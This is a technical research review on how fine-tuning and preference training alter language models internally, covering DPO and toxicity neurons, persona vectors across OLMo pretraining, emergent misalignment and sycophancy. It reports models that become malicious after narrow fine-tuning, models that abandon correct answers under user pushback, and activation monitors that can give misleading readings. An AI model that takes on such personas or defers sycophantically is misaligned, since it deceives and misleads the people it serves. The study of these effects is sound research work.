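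Newer crosscoders are better at finding differences between models but don't remove the ambiguity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model, because standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. On artificial data with known concepts, this version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but generally also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labeled as exclusive. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behavior through small shifts in activations that standard crosscoders miss, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a training objective for reconstructing the difference between models. In ten fine-tuned models, it found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behavior.

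Studies of mathematical training give more support to the idea that tuning mostly adjusts existing features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that SFT on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of features in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning. Unlike a base dictionary, this one could include features that emerged during training. Only about ten features changed substantially, and most of those that grew stronger related to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of mathematical expressions.

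Adding the strengthened features to the starting model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the features mainly reproduced the improvement in formatting. A longer training run improved accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The study is therefore evidence that short training reuses formatting features, but it is weaker evidence about how a model acquires a complex behavior such as refusal.

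A large change in a feature's activation also doesn't mean that the feature causes the new behavior. OpenAI says this about its own method on its alignment blog. The method selects the features that changed most, then steers the model with each one to test its effect. For refusal in Gemma-2-2B, researchers could first check which texts activate the 59 features that appeared only on the chat model's list when they are run in the base model. They could then give the base model harmful requests formatted as conversations and add the features to see whether it refuses more. If the features had another role in the base model and produced refusals only after tuning, the case for repurposing would be much stronger.

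## Toxicity neurons under preference training

Studies of toxic language can isolate the effect of one training stage, unlike comparisons between base and chat models, because the researchers themselves ran DPO on pretrained models. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, DPO cut toxic output by about half or more but barely changed the weights of the neurons that promote toxic words. Researchers first concluded that DPO worked by making these neurons less active. Later work showed that their reduced activity explains only part of the drop in toxicity, and very little of it in two of the larger models.

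### What DPO rewards

DPO uses a set of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

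where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each term inside the brackets acts as a reward for making a response more likely than it was at the start. The loss falls when this reward grows for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model gives a polite continuation a probability of 0.02 and an insult 0.04, and training changes these to 0.04 and 0.01. The ratios of new to old probability are 2 and 0.25, and their logarithms differ by 2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.59, down from 0.69 before training. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0025 would give the same loss, so the DPO loss can fall even if both responses become less likely.

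Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from the reference. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to toxicity or to any part of the network, so training can use whatever weight changes shift the relative probabilities.

### Intact neurons with lower activity

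In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then picked the 128 of the model's 98,304 feed-forward neurons whose output weights were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these neurons raise the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting the output weights of one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

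The team then ran DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, which lowered the score to 0.208. Every set of weights they compared, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The toxic neurons had nevertheless become less active. GPT-2's neurons have no separate gate, so neuron $j$'s activation is $\sigma(g_j \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is now the neuron's nonlinear function. If $g_j$ hasn't changed, the drop in activation must come from a change in the input $x$.

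Lee and colleagues traced the change in input to small shifts in the output weights of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons are inactive on a given token, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value rather than zero. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and DPO changes their output weights by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron adds 0.001 along that direction, and together they move the residual stream by 1. That shift can be enough to keep a toxic neuron from activating, although no single weight has changed much.

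The toxic neurons could still promote toxic words when they activated, and Lee and colleagues found that the toxic behavior was easy to bring back. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

### Attributing the reduction to individual neurons

According to this account, DPO makes many small changes, and those changes work by turning down the toxic neurons. A 2024 workshop abstract, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, disputes the second claim, attributing only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to deactivated toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) give the full analysis in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, using the same model and prompts as Lee and colleagues.

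Yang and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream lay along the probe's direction $w$, before and after DPO. The reduction due to neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \left(z_j^{\text{pre}} d_j^{\text{pre}} - z_j^{\text{DPO}} d_j^{\text{DPO}}\right)\cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

They averaged activations over all prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Since the output weights $d_j$ hardly change, almost all of $\Delta_j$ comes from the change in activation.

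The four invented neurons below show the ways a neuron can reduce toxicity. "Alignment" is the component of a neuron's output weights along the probe's direction, and multiplying it by the activation gives the neuron's contribution.

| Neuron | Alignment | Activation | Contribution to toxicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.50 → 1.10 | 1.50 → 1.10 | 0.40 |
| B | −2.0 | −0.16 → −0.01 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.30 |
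| C | 2.0 | −0.02 → −0.12 | −0.04 → −0.24 | 0.20 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.30 → 0.40 | −0.30 → −0.40 | 0.10 |

The four reductions add up to 1.00, lowering the total contribution from 1.48 to 0.48. Neuron A is a toxic neuron that has become less active, as Lee and colleagues describe. Neuron B's output weights point away from toxicity, but its negative activation reversed their effect, so it was adding toxicity and now adds less. Neurons C and D reduce toxicity more than before.

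In GPT-2 medium, neurons like A accounted for 31.8% of the reduction and neurons like B for 37.3%. Neurons like C and D together accounted for the remaining 30.9%, so less than a third of the reduction came from a stronger opposing signal.

The 31.8% also covers far more neurons than Lee and colleagues identified, because a neuron counts as type A even if its output weights point only slightly toward toxicity. Only 36 of the 128 most toxic neurons had positive activations that DPO could lower. Yang and colleagues attribute 4.9% of the reduction to toxic neurons of this kind.

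These percentages leave out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity grew, about 42% of the total. The reductions sum to 48.0, but the net fall was 7.2, so increases elsewhere canceled about 85% of them. Type A's 31.8% share of the reductions is about 15.3, more than twice the net fall. If the 4.9% is also a share of the reductions, it is about 2.4, or a third of the net fall. The attribution therefore can't show how much the toxic neurons matter.

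### Testing the neurons in four models

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test the causal role of the 128 toxic neurons. In GPT-2 medium before DPO, they set these neurons to their average activations in the model after DPO. This lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.404, which is 20% of the drop that DPO produced. Setting the neurons to zero lowered it about as much, to 0.409.

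In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), including Lee, repeated the test on three larger models. They used twice as many toxic neurons (256) and a different toxicity classifier, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The last four columns give the percentage of DPO's effect that patching reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | 256 toxic neurons | Type A | Types A and B | All four types |
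|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 24 | 41 | 98 | 121 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2 | 7 | 62 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16 | 2 | 63 | 117 |

The original explanation fits GPT-2 better than it fits the larger models. In Llama and Gemma, suppressing the most toxic neurons had almost no effect. Even patching every type A neuron (about 61,000 in Llama) reproduced only 3% of DPO's effect. The effects of different groups of neurons also aren't additive. In Mistral, the 256 toxic neurons had a larger effect than all of the roughly 71,000 type A neurons.

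### How much the four groups explain

It's less certain that the four groups describe how DPO works, because a neuron belongs to a group only if its change reduced toxicity along the probe's direction. If activations changed at random, about half of all neurons would still reduce toxicity, and in a model where half the activations are negative, each type would make up about a quarter of those neurons. In Llama, 53% of neurons reduced toxicity, and each type made up 24–26% of these.

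Yang and colleagues describe the activation changes as largely random. In all four models, the correlation between a neuron's change and its alignment with the probe was below 0.005. Patching all four groups keeps the changes that happen to help and drops the rest, so it is unsurprising that patching could outdo DPO. The study lacks a comparison with a random weight update of the same size, with the helpful half of its activation changes selected in the same way.

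A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. The researchers changed activations by 1%, lowering them in neurons aligned with the probe and raising them in neurons aligned against it. Changing 55% of neurons this way matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, though the text generated from Wikipedia prompts overlapped less with the real articles. Many tiny changes can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, but this doesn't prove that DPO works the same way.

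The analysis also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, roughly corresponding to swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of neurons pointed toward toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. A neuron's type would therefore depend on the kind of toxicity. Lee and colleagues used their probe to generate the toxic examples for DPO, and the 2025 study used the same kind of training pairs. Training on more varied examples might affect other directions.

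### Stable weights and a misleading monitor

The toxic neurons persist by the weight-change test, and their output weights still promote the same words, but the model's behavior has changed a great deal. The stable weights of hallucination neurons are therefore also weak evidence about behavior.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used other preference methods to train three models of 3–4 billion parameters. They applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so no feed-forward weights changed. Yet in an extreme case, one method, ORPO, reduced Llama-3.2-3B's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

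Monitoring the neurons' activations instead of their weights wouldn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues set the 256 toxic neurons in base Llama to their average activations after DPO, the model's toxicity score was still 0.488, about twice that of the DPO-trained model. A monitor that averaged those 256 activations would have given the same reading for both models. Similarly, if later training undid DPO's changes in other neurons, toxic output could return with little change in the monitored ones. A monitor that reads the whole residual stream could detect the other neurons' contributions, though it would need testing on the new model too.

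### Other preference methods

Training on preference pairs doesn't always change toxic neurons as little as DPO does. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduced REPO, which uses the same kind of pairs. REPO trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text by the model's activations at each token, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. On toxic test examples, REPO reduced GPT-2 small's toxicity score from 0.28 to 0.10, while DPO reduced it to 0.15.

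REPO changed the model's weights more than DPO did, and it changed the activations of the most toxic neurons much more. Lee and colleagues had suggested that DPO's changes are small and widespread because it penalizes moving away from the reference model. But REPO also penalizes this, at least on harmless text, so such a penalty doesn't by itself prevent large changes to particular neurons.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also measured the size of each activation change under DPO, ignoring its sign, and found the largest changes in the neurons that pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations in Yang and colleagues' study, because large changes in both directions can average out to no correlation. So DPO may affect toxic neurons more than most, even though those neurons explain little of the reduction in toxicity.

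Sinha and colleagues compared six methods, including DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. They trained new probes on each model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. In Llama and Qwen, DPO made the two kinds of response harder to separate, while PPO left the separation about the same. This suggests that results for DPO may not carry over to RLHF. However, the study concerns general preferences rather than toxicity, starts from models that had already been post-trained, and includes no causal tests.

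Yang and colleagues found that a few toxic neurons can't account for DPO's effect in four models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they studied only one behavior and one kind of training data. They expect similar patterns after SFT and RLHF but did not test either method. They also applied DPO directly to pretrained models, whereas developers normally run it after SFT, when a model may already produce much less toxic text.

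## Persona directions from early pretraining to the finished model

The toxicity studies compared models only before and after DPO, whereas *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR. It tracked persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits such as malice or sycophancy. The paper concludes that these vectors form within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steer the finished model, but the evidence for steering comes mainly from vectors taken at the end of pretraining. Those work less well than the finished model's own vectors, and the earliest ones have almost no effect on the finished model, except for sycophancy. The study doesn't show that the finished model itself uses these directions. Experiments on fine-tuning with harmful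 data come closer to showing that.

### Extracting a vector and steering with it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like the refusal and truthfulness directions, a persona vector is a difference in average activations at one layer $l$, here between responses in which the model shows a trait and responses in which it shows the opposite:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}.$$

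Researchers can use a system prompt to tell an instruct model to show a trait. For the pretraining checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex, for example as someone who sets out to cause harm, and had the model continue an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They used 100 prompts for each side of a trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept those that scored above 50 on both.

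To steer a model, they added the vector to the residual stream as it wrote:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert},$$

where $c$ is the chosen strength and $\mu_l$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered. This scaling matters because activation lengths varied greatly over pretraining. Suppose they average 20 at one checkpoint and 80 at another. A vector of length 10 would be half the size of the activations in the first model but only an eighth in the second, so the second might appear to have lost the trait. With $c = 0.5$, the formula adds a vector of length 10 to the first and 40 to the second.

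The team used 17 pretraining checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They measured how much steering raised the average trait score on 20 new, neutral prompts, with ten continuations per prompt.

### When the vectors appear

The first usable vectors came from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints produced text that was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the directions may have existed before the method could extract them. Steering the 12.6-billion-token checkpoint with its own vectors raised the evil score by 9.7 points, the sycophantic score by 12.1 and the impolite score by 16.9.

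Humor took longer. The first vector with a significant effect came at 29 billion tokens and added only 2.0 points. The gain stayed at or below 9 points at every later pretraining checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humor requires language skills the model was still acquiring.

The results are too noisy for small differences between checkpoints to mean much. The sycophancy vector added 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens, 42.5 at 415 billion and 16.2 at the end of pretraining.

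For comparison, the team steered five checkpoints with random directions of the same length. They also made vectors from the same responses after randomly swapping the labels that marked which responses showed the trait. Both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. The effects in early checkpoints therefore depend on the trait and don't come from disturbing the model. However, the team reports these controls only for checkpoints steered with their own vectors, not for vectors moved from one checkpoint to another.

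### Pretraining vectors in the finished model

The table shows how many points each vector added to the finished model's trait score. The last row uses vectors extracted from the finished model.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens (0.2%) | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 (not significant) | none extracted |
| 210 billion tokens (3%) | 5.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 (not significant) | 0.2 |
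| 3.0 trillion tokens (49%) | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| End of pretraining | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Finished model | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

Sycophancy fits the main claim best, because even the earliest sycophancy vector had a modest effect. The earliest evil vector's effect was statistically significant but only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until about halfway through pretraining.

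Vectors from the end of pretraining worked on the finished model for all four traits, which is good evidence that post-training left the model responsive to them. They had 58% of the effect of the finished model's own vectors for evil, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humor. The impoliteness results aren't directly comparable because the team used a different layer and strength for each vector.

### Changes at SFT, DPO and RLVR

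OLMo's developers released a checkpoint from each post-training stage, so the team could see at which stages the vectors weakened. Each table cell gives the effect after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Trait | Vector from the end of pretraining | Each model's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0, 12.6, 11.3 | 32.3, 17.2, 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8, 7.7, 7.1 | 41.5, 26.1, 20.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0, 10.3, 9.6 | 2.5, 17.8, 20.6 |
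| Humorous | 6.4, 3.2, 1.2 | 23.3, 11.0, 8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that suppression happens mainly at DPO. The results for the pretraining vectors support this for evil, impoliteness and humor, since DPO roughly halved their effects, but the drop for sycophancy was smaller. RLVR usually made less difference, though the effect of an impoliteness vector taken slightly earlier in pretraining fell from 13.0 to 6.9 after RLVR. These figures measure how much the same steering changes each model's behavior, not how evil or sycophantic the model is in normal use.

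Impoliteness shows the opposite pattern when each model is steered with its own vector. The effect was 2.5 points after SFT, which wasn't significant, and 17.8 after DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the low figure to the polite style of SFT examples. But the pretraining vector raised the same SFT model's impoliteness by 20.0 points, so the model could still be steered toward impoliteness. The SFT model's own vector may have been poorly extracted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the standard method couldn't extract a vector from one model but a vector from a related fine-tuned version worked.

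The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B and found vectors at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. In the finished model, vectors from the end of pretraining raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, while the earliest vectors raised them by 3.5 (not significant) and 9.4. Evil vectors from any checkpoint added less than 10 points. The replication therefore supports transfer from late pretraining more than from the beginning. It used only one post-trained version of Apertus, so it can't test whether DPO causes the suppression.

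### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. If $e$ is an early vector and $f$ the final one, both scaled to length 1, the early vector splits into a part along $f$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$e = 0.3\,f + 0.95\,u, \qquad u \perp f.$$

The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the shared part makes up 9% of the early vector's squared length and the unshared part 91%. The angle between the vectors is about 73°. Their cosine of 0.3 is still far larger than chance would produce, because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

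Neighboring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, and most of the change came early. Small changes can still add up to a large one. If a vector turns 18° four times in the same plane and direction, each version has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the previous one, but the last has a similarity of only 0.31 with the first.

An early vector could turn this far and still work if only the part it shares with the final vector affects behavior. Steering with $e$ at a length of 10 adds 3 units along $f$ and 9.5 units along $u$. If $u$ has no effect on later layers, this is the same as steering with the final vector at 30% strength. If the effect is also proportional to strength, the earliest vectors should add about 3.4 points for evil, 2.1 for sycophancy and 2.9 for impoliteness in the finished model. The measured effects were 0.1, 4.7 and 0.8, so the prediction is too high for evil and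 impoliteness and too low for sycophancy. This mismatch doesn't rule the explanation out, because steering effects are often not proportional to strength and the sycophancy vector moved less during pretraining than the others.

The unshared part could also have its own effect on the trait. To test how much the extraction method matters, Moskvoretskii and colleagues made three evil vectors from the final base model, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with each other, yet each raised the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average. They also produced different kinds of evil. Sadism, for example, was very rare with the dialogue vector. The judge gives all of these kinds a high score, so two vectors can pass the same test while changing the model in different ways. The kinds of evil in the responses used to make the vectors also changed over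 time, with sadism becoming more common early in pretraining.

Some of the drift may be noise, because early models produced fewer usable responses and an average over fewer responses is less precise. The choice of judge model explains little of the drift, since vectors made with a different judge had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals.

### Does post-training inherit the direction?

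Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer from the transfer that post-training inherits directions formed in pretraining rather than creating new ones. This is plausible for vectors from the end of pretraining, but steering alone can't establish it. It shows how adding a vector changes the model's behavior, whereas the unsteered model may produce the same trait without using that direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this point mathematically. For a small push, the change in a model's output scores is roughly $\alpha J v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength and the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each direction. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$, then

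$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect although they point in different directions. Behavior can't reveal which of them the model uses.

Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They added random vectors at right angles to $v$ and found little change in the output, but these vectors had length 1 regardless of the length of $v$, so they may have been too small to matter. In another test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects. Vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite ways, so the steering was probably too weak to do much.

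The study omits two tests that would help explain the OLMo result. In the first, researchers would split each early vector into the part it shares with the final vector and the remainder. They would then steer the finished model with each part separately, and with random vectors that also have a cosine of 0.3 with the final vector. If the random vectors worked as well as the early ones, the shared part would explain the whole transfer. In the second, researchers would remove the pretraining direction from the finished model and check whether the model still showed the trait when asked to.

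Other evidence also suggests that base and instruct models organize characters similarly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for hundreds of roles, such as editor and jester, and looked for the main axes along which they differed. In Gemma 2 27B, these axes were nearly identical in the base and instruct versions. However, both versions processed the same responses, all written by the instruct model, so some of the similarity may come from the text. One axis separates the default assistant from other characters. In base models, it mainly promotes helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches, which suggests that post-training drew on characters the model had already learned.

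### Misaligned personas under narrow fine-tuning

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that shifts along persona vectors tracked changes in a model's traits during fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues summarize that work as showing that post-training can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the same idea to explain why training on insecure code can bring out a broadly "evil" character. But a shift along a persona vector could result from the change in character rather than cause it.

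*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test which features cause emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrowly bad examples to become malicious on unrelated questions. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in one field, such as health or car repair. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that was trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, they kept the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering.

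The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, so the direction already had this effect before the harmful training. Subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a persona makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the persona, including its other traits.

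The rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It was already visible when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the team's tests found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Researchers could therefore still use a dictionary made before fine-tuning to detect warning signs afterward, though Wang and colleagues caution that longer and broader training might require other tools.

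Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice. Of 126 features they selected as likely causes, 25 produced misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on attempts to unlock a harmful persona, produced misalignment in 62% of answers.

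A large rise in activation wasn't enough to identify the features that cause misalignment. For three of the models, the team also steered with random features from among the 200 whose activation had risen most. Steering with these produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also didn't show that a fine-tuned model relied on it. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment didn't reliably repair the fine-tuned models. The OLMo study likewise leaves open whether a model uses the features that can steer it.

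*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) came closer to testing whether the model uses such directions. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activation defined a small set of directions, or subspace, that was largely shared across four subjects.

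Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the original subspace's direction to the model before any harmful training made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random vector of equal length had no such effect. In a model that had already learned the bad behavior, removing the subspace during generation eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore mattered much more for learning the behavior than for expressing it afterward.

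Some of that prevention may have come from blocking learning altogether, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. The random subspace may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity, which would make it a weak comparison.

Intervening on the weights had no comparable effect. Blocking weight updates along the subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, and editing the persona component out of the weights after training didn't remove the behavior. That component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. As with the toxicity neurons, a direction can strongly affect behavior while accounting for very little of the weight change from training.

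Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruct model, so it could have formed in pretraining or in post-training. Researchers could use OLMo's public checkpoints to find out which, by extracting the subspace from the base model and removing it during the same kind of harmful fine-tuning.

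## Sycophancy at each stage of training

Sycophancy includes at least two behaviors that seem to emerge at different stages of training. Base models already lean toward answers that the user suggests in the prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason or an alternative comes mostly from later training. The internal evidence is similarly split. A small set of attention heads that carries suggested answers seems to persist from the base model, while the directions that predict when a model will give in mostly form during post-training.

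### Gap, push and flip

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of models with 7–8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. For OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, they had checkpoints saved after each post-training stage. They showed the models four sets of multiple-choice questions, each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probabilities the models gave to the option letters.

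The gap is the lead of the model's own answer $a$ over the suggested option $x$, measured in log-odds. The push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. If $p_0$ is the model's probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ its probability with it, then

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s.$$

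A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

A user's suggestion can shift a base model and its instruct version equally but change only the base model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B. Without the suggestion, the base model gives C a probability of 0.50 and B 0.25, so the gap between their log-probabilities is log 2, or 0.69. The instruct model gives them 0.96 and 0.02, a gap of 3.87. Suppose the suggestion reduces both gaps by 1.5. The base model's gap falls to −0.81, which makes B about 2.2 times as likely as C. The instruct model's gap falls to 2.37, so C is still about 11 times as likely as B.

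Real models differ in much the same way. Post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty, although accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. A low flip rate can therefore reflect a large lead rather than resistance to the user, and a model with larger leads is also harder to correct when it is wrong. To separate the effect of the lead from resistance to the user, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model answered correctly into five groups by the size of the lead.

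### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model moved toward the suggested option, and how far it moved depended on who made the claim and how. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases (ten pairs, five lineages and four question sets), the same suggestion had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. This is strong agreement, although the cases aren't independent and the pairs are those the paper's argument relies on rather than a random sample.

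Some of the shift toward a suggested answer is only priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, without claiming that B is correct. In base models, a claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention, while a claim from the professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds to it. Post-training raised that addition to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 lineage. Post-training therefore preserved the ranking of sources, but some recipes made models much more responsive to credible ones.

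### Giving up an answer in conversation

In a second test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be scored dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every firmness group, and almost none in the firmest. Exceptions included Qwen2.5's less firmly held answers and one question set with only two options. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped answers more often than its base at every level of firmness. Released models dropped over half of their loosely held answers and 6–52% of their firmest.

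Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu-3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at SFT, DPO and the final stage.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Base models weren't reliably resistant either. Llama-3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions at every level of firmness. The finding that base models keep their answers therefore applies to bare objections, not to all pushback.

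Huang and Cai (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026) found that models capitulated more before post-training than after it. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral accounts, such as one from a person who had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), added a reply from the user and read the model's second verdict. To measure the effect of pressure, they took the rate at which the model switched verdicts under pressure and subtracted the rate after a neutral remark. The subtraction matters because OLMo-3-7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, switched 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

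In most lineages, an opposing opinion already made the base model switch more often. In OLMo-3-7B, the extra switching rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus-8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the base and released models was only 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

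The two studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues counted only answers the model had chosen itself and got right, while Huang and Cai inserted verdicts the model might never have given. An opposing opinion also names the alternative, which a bare objection doesn't. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because bare objections also became more effective in OLMo-3 before post-training. The choice of models probably matters too. A recent base model may have seen many instructions and conversations, which blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training.

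### SFT, preference training and the data behind them

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published sycophancy tests at each training stage of three open models. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, where 50% is neutral. The advice test measures habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. Scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

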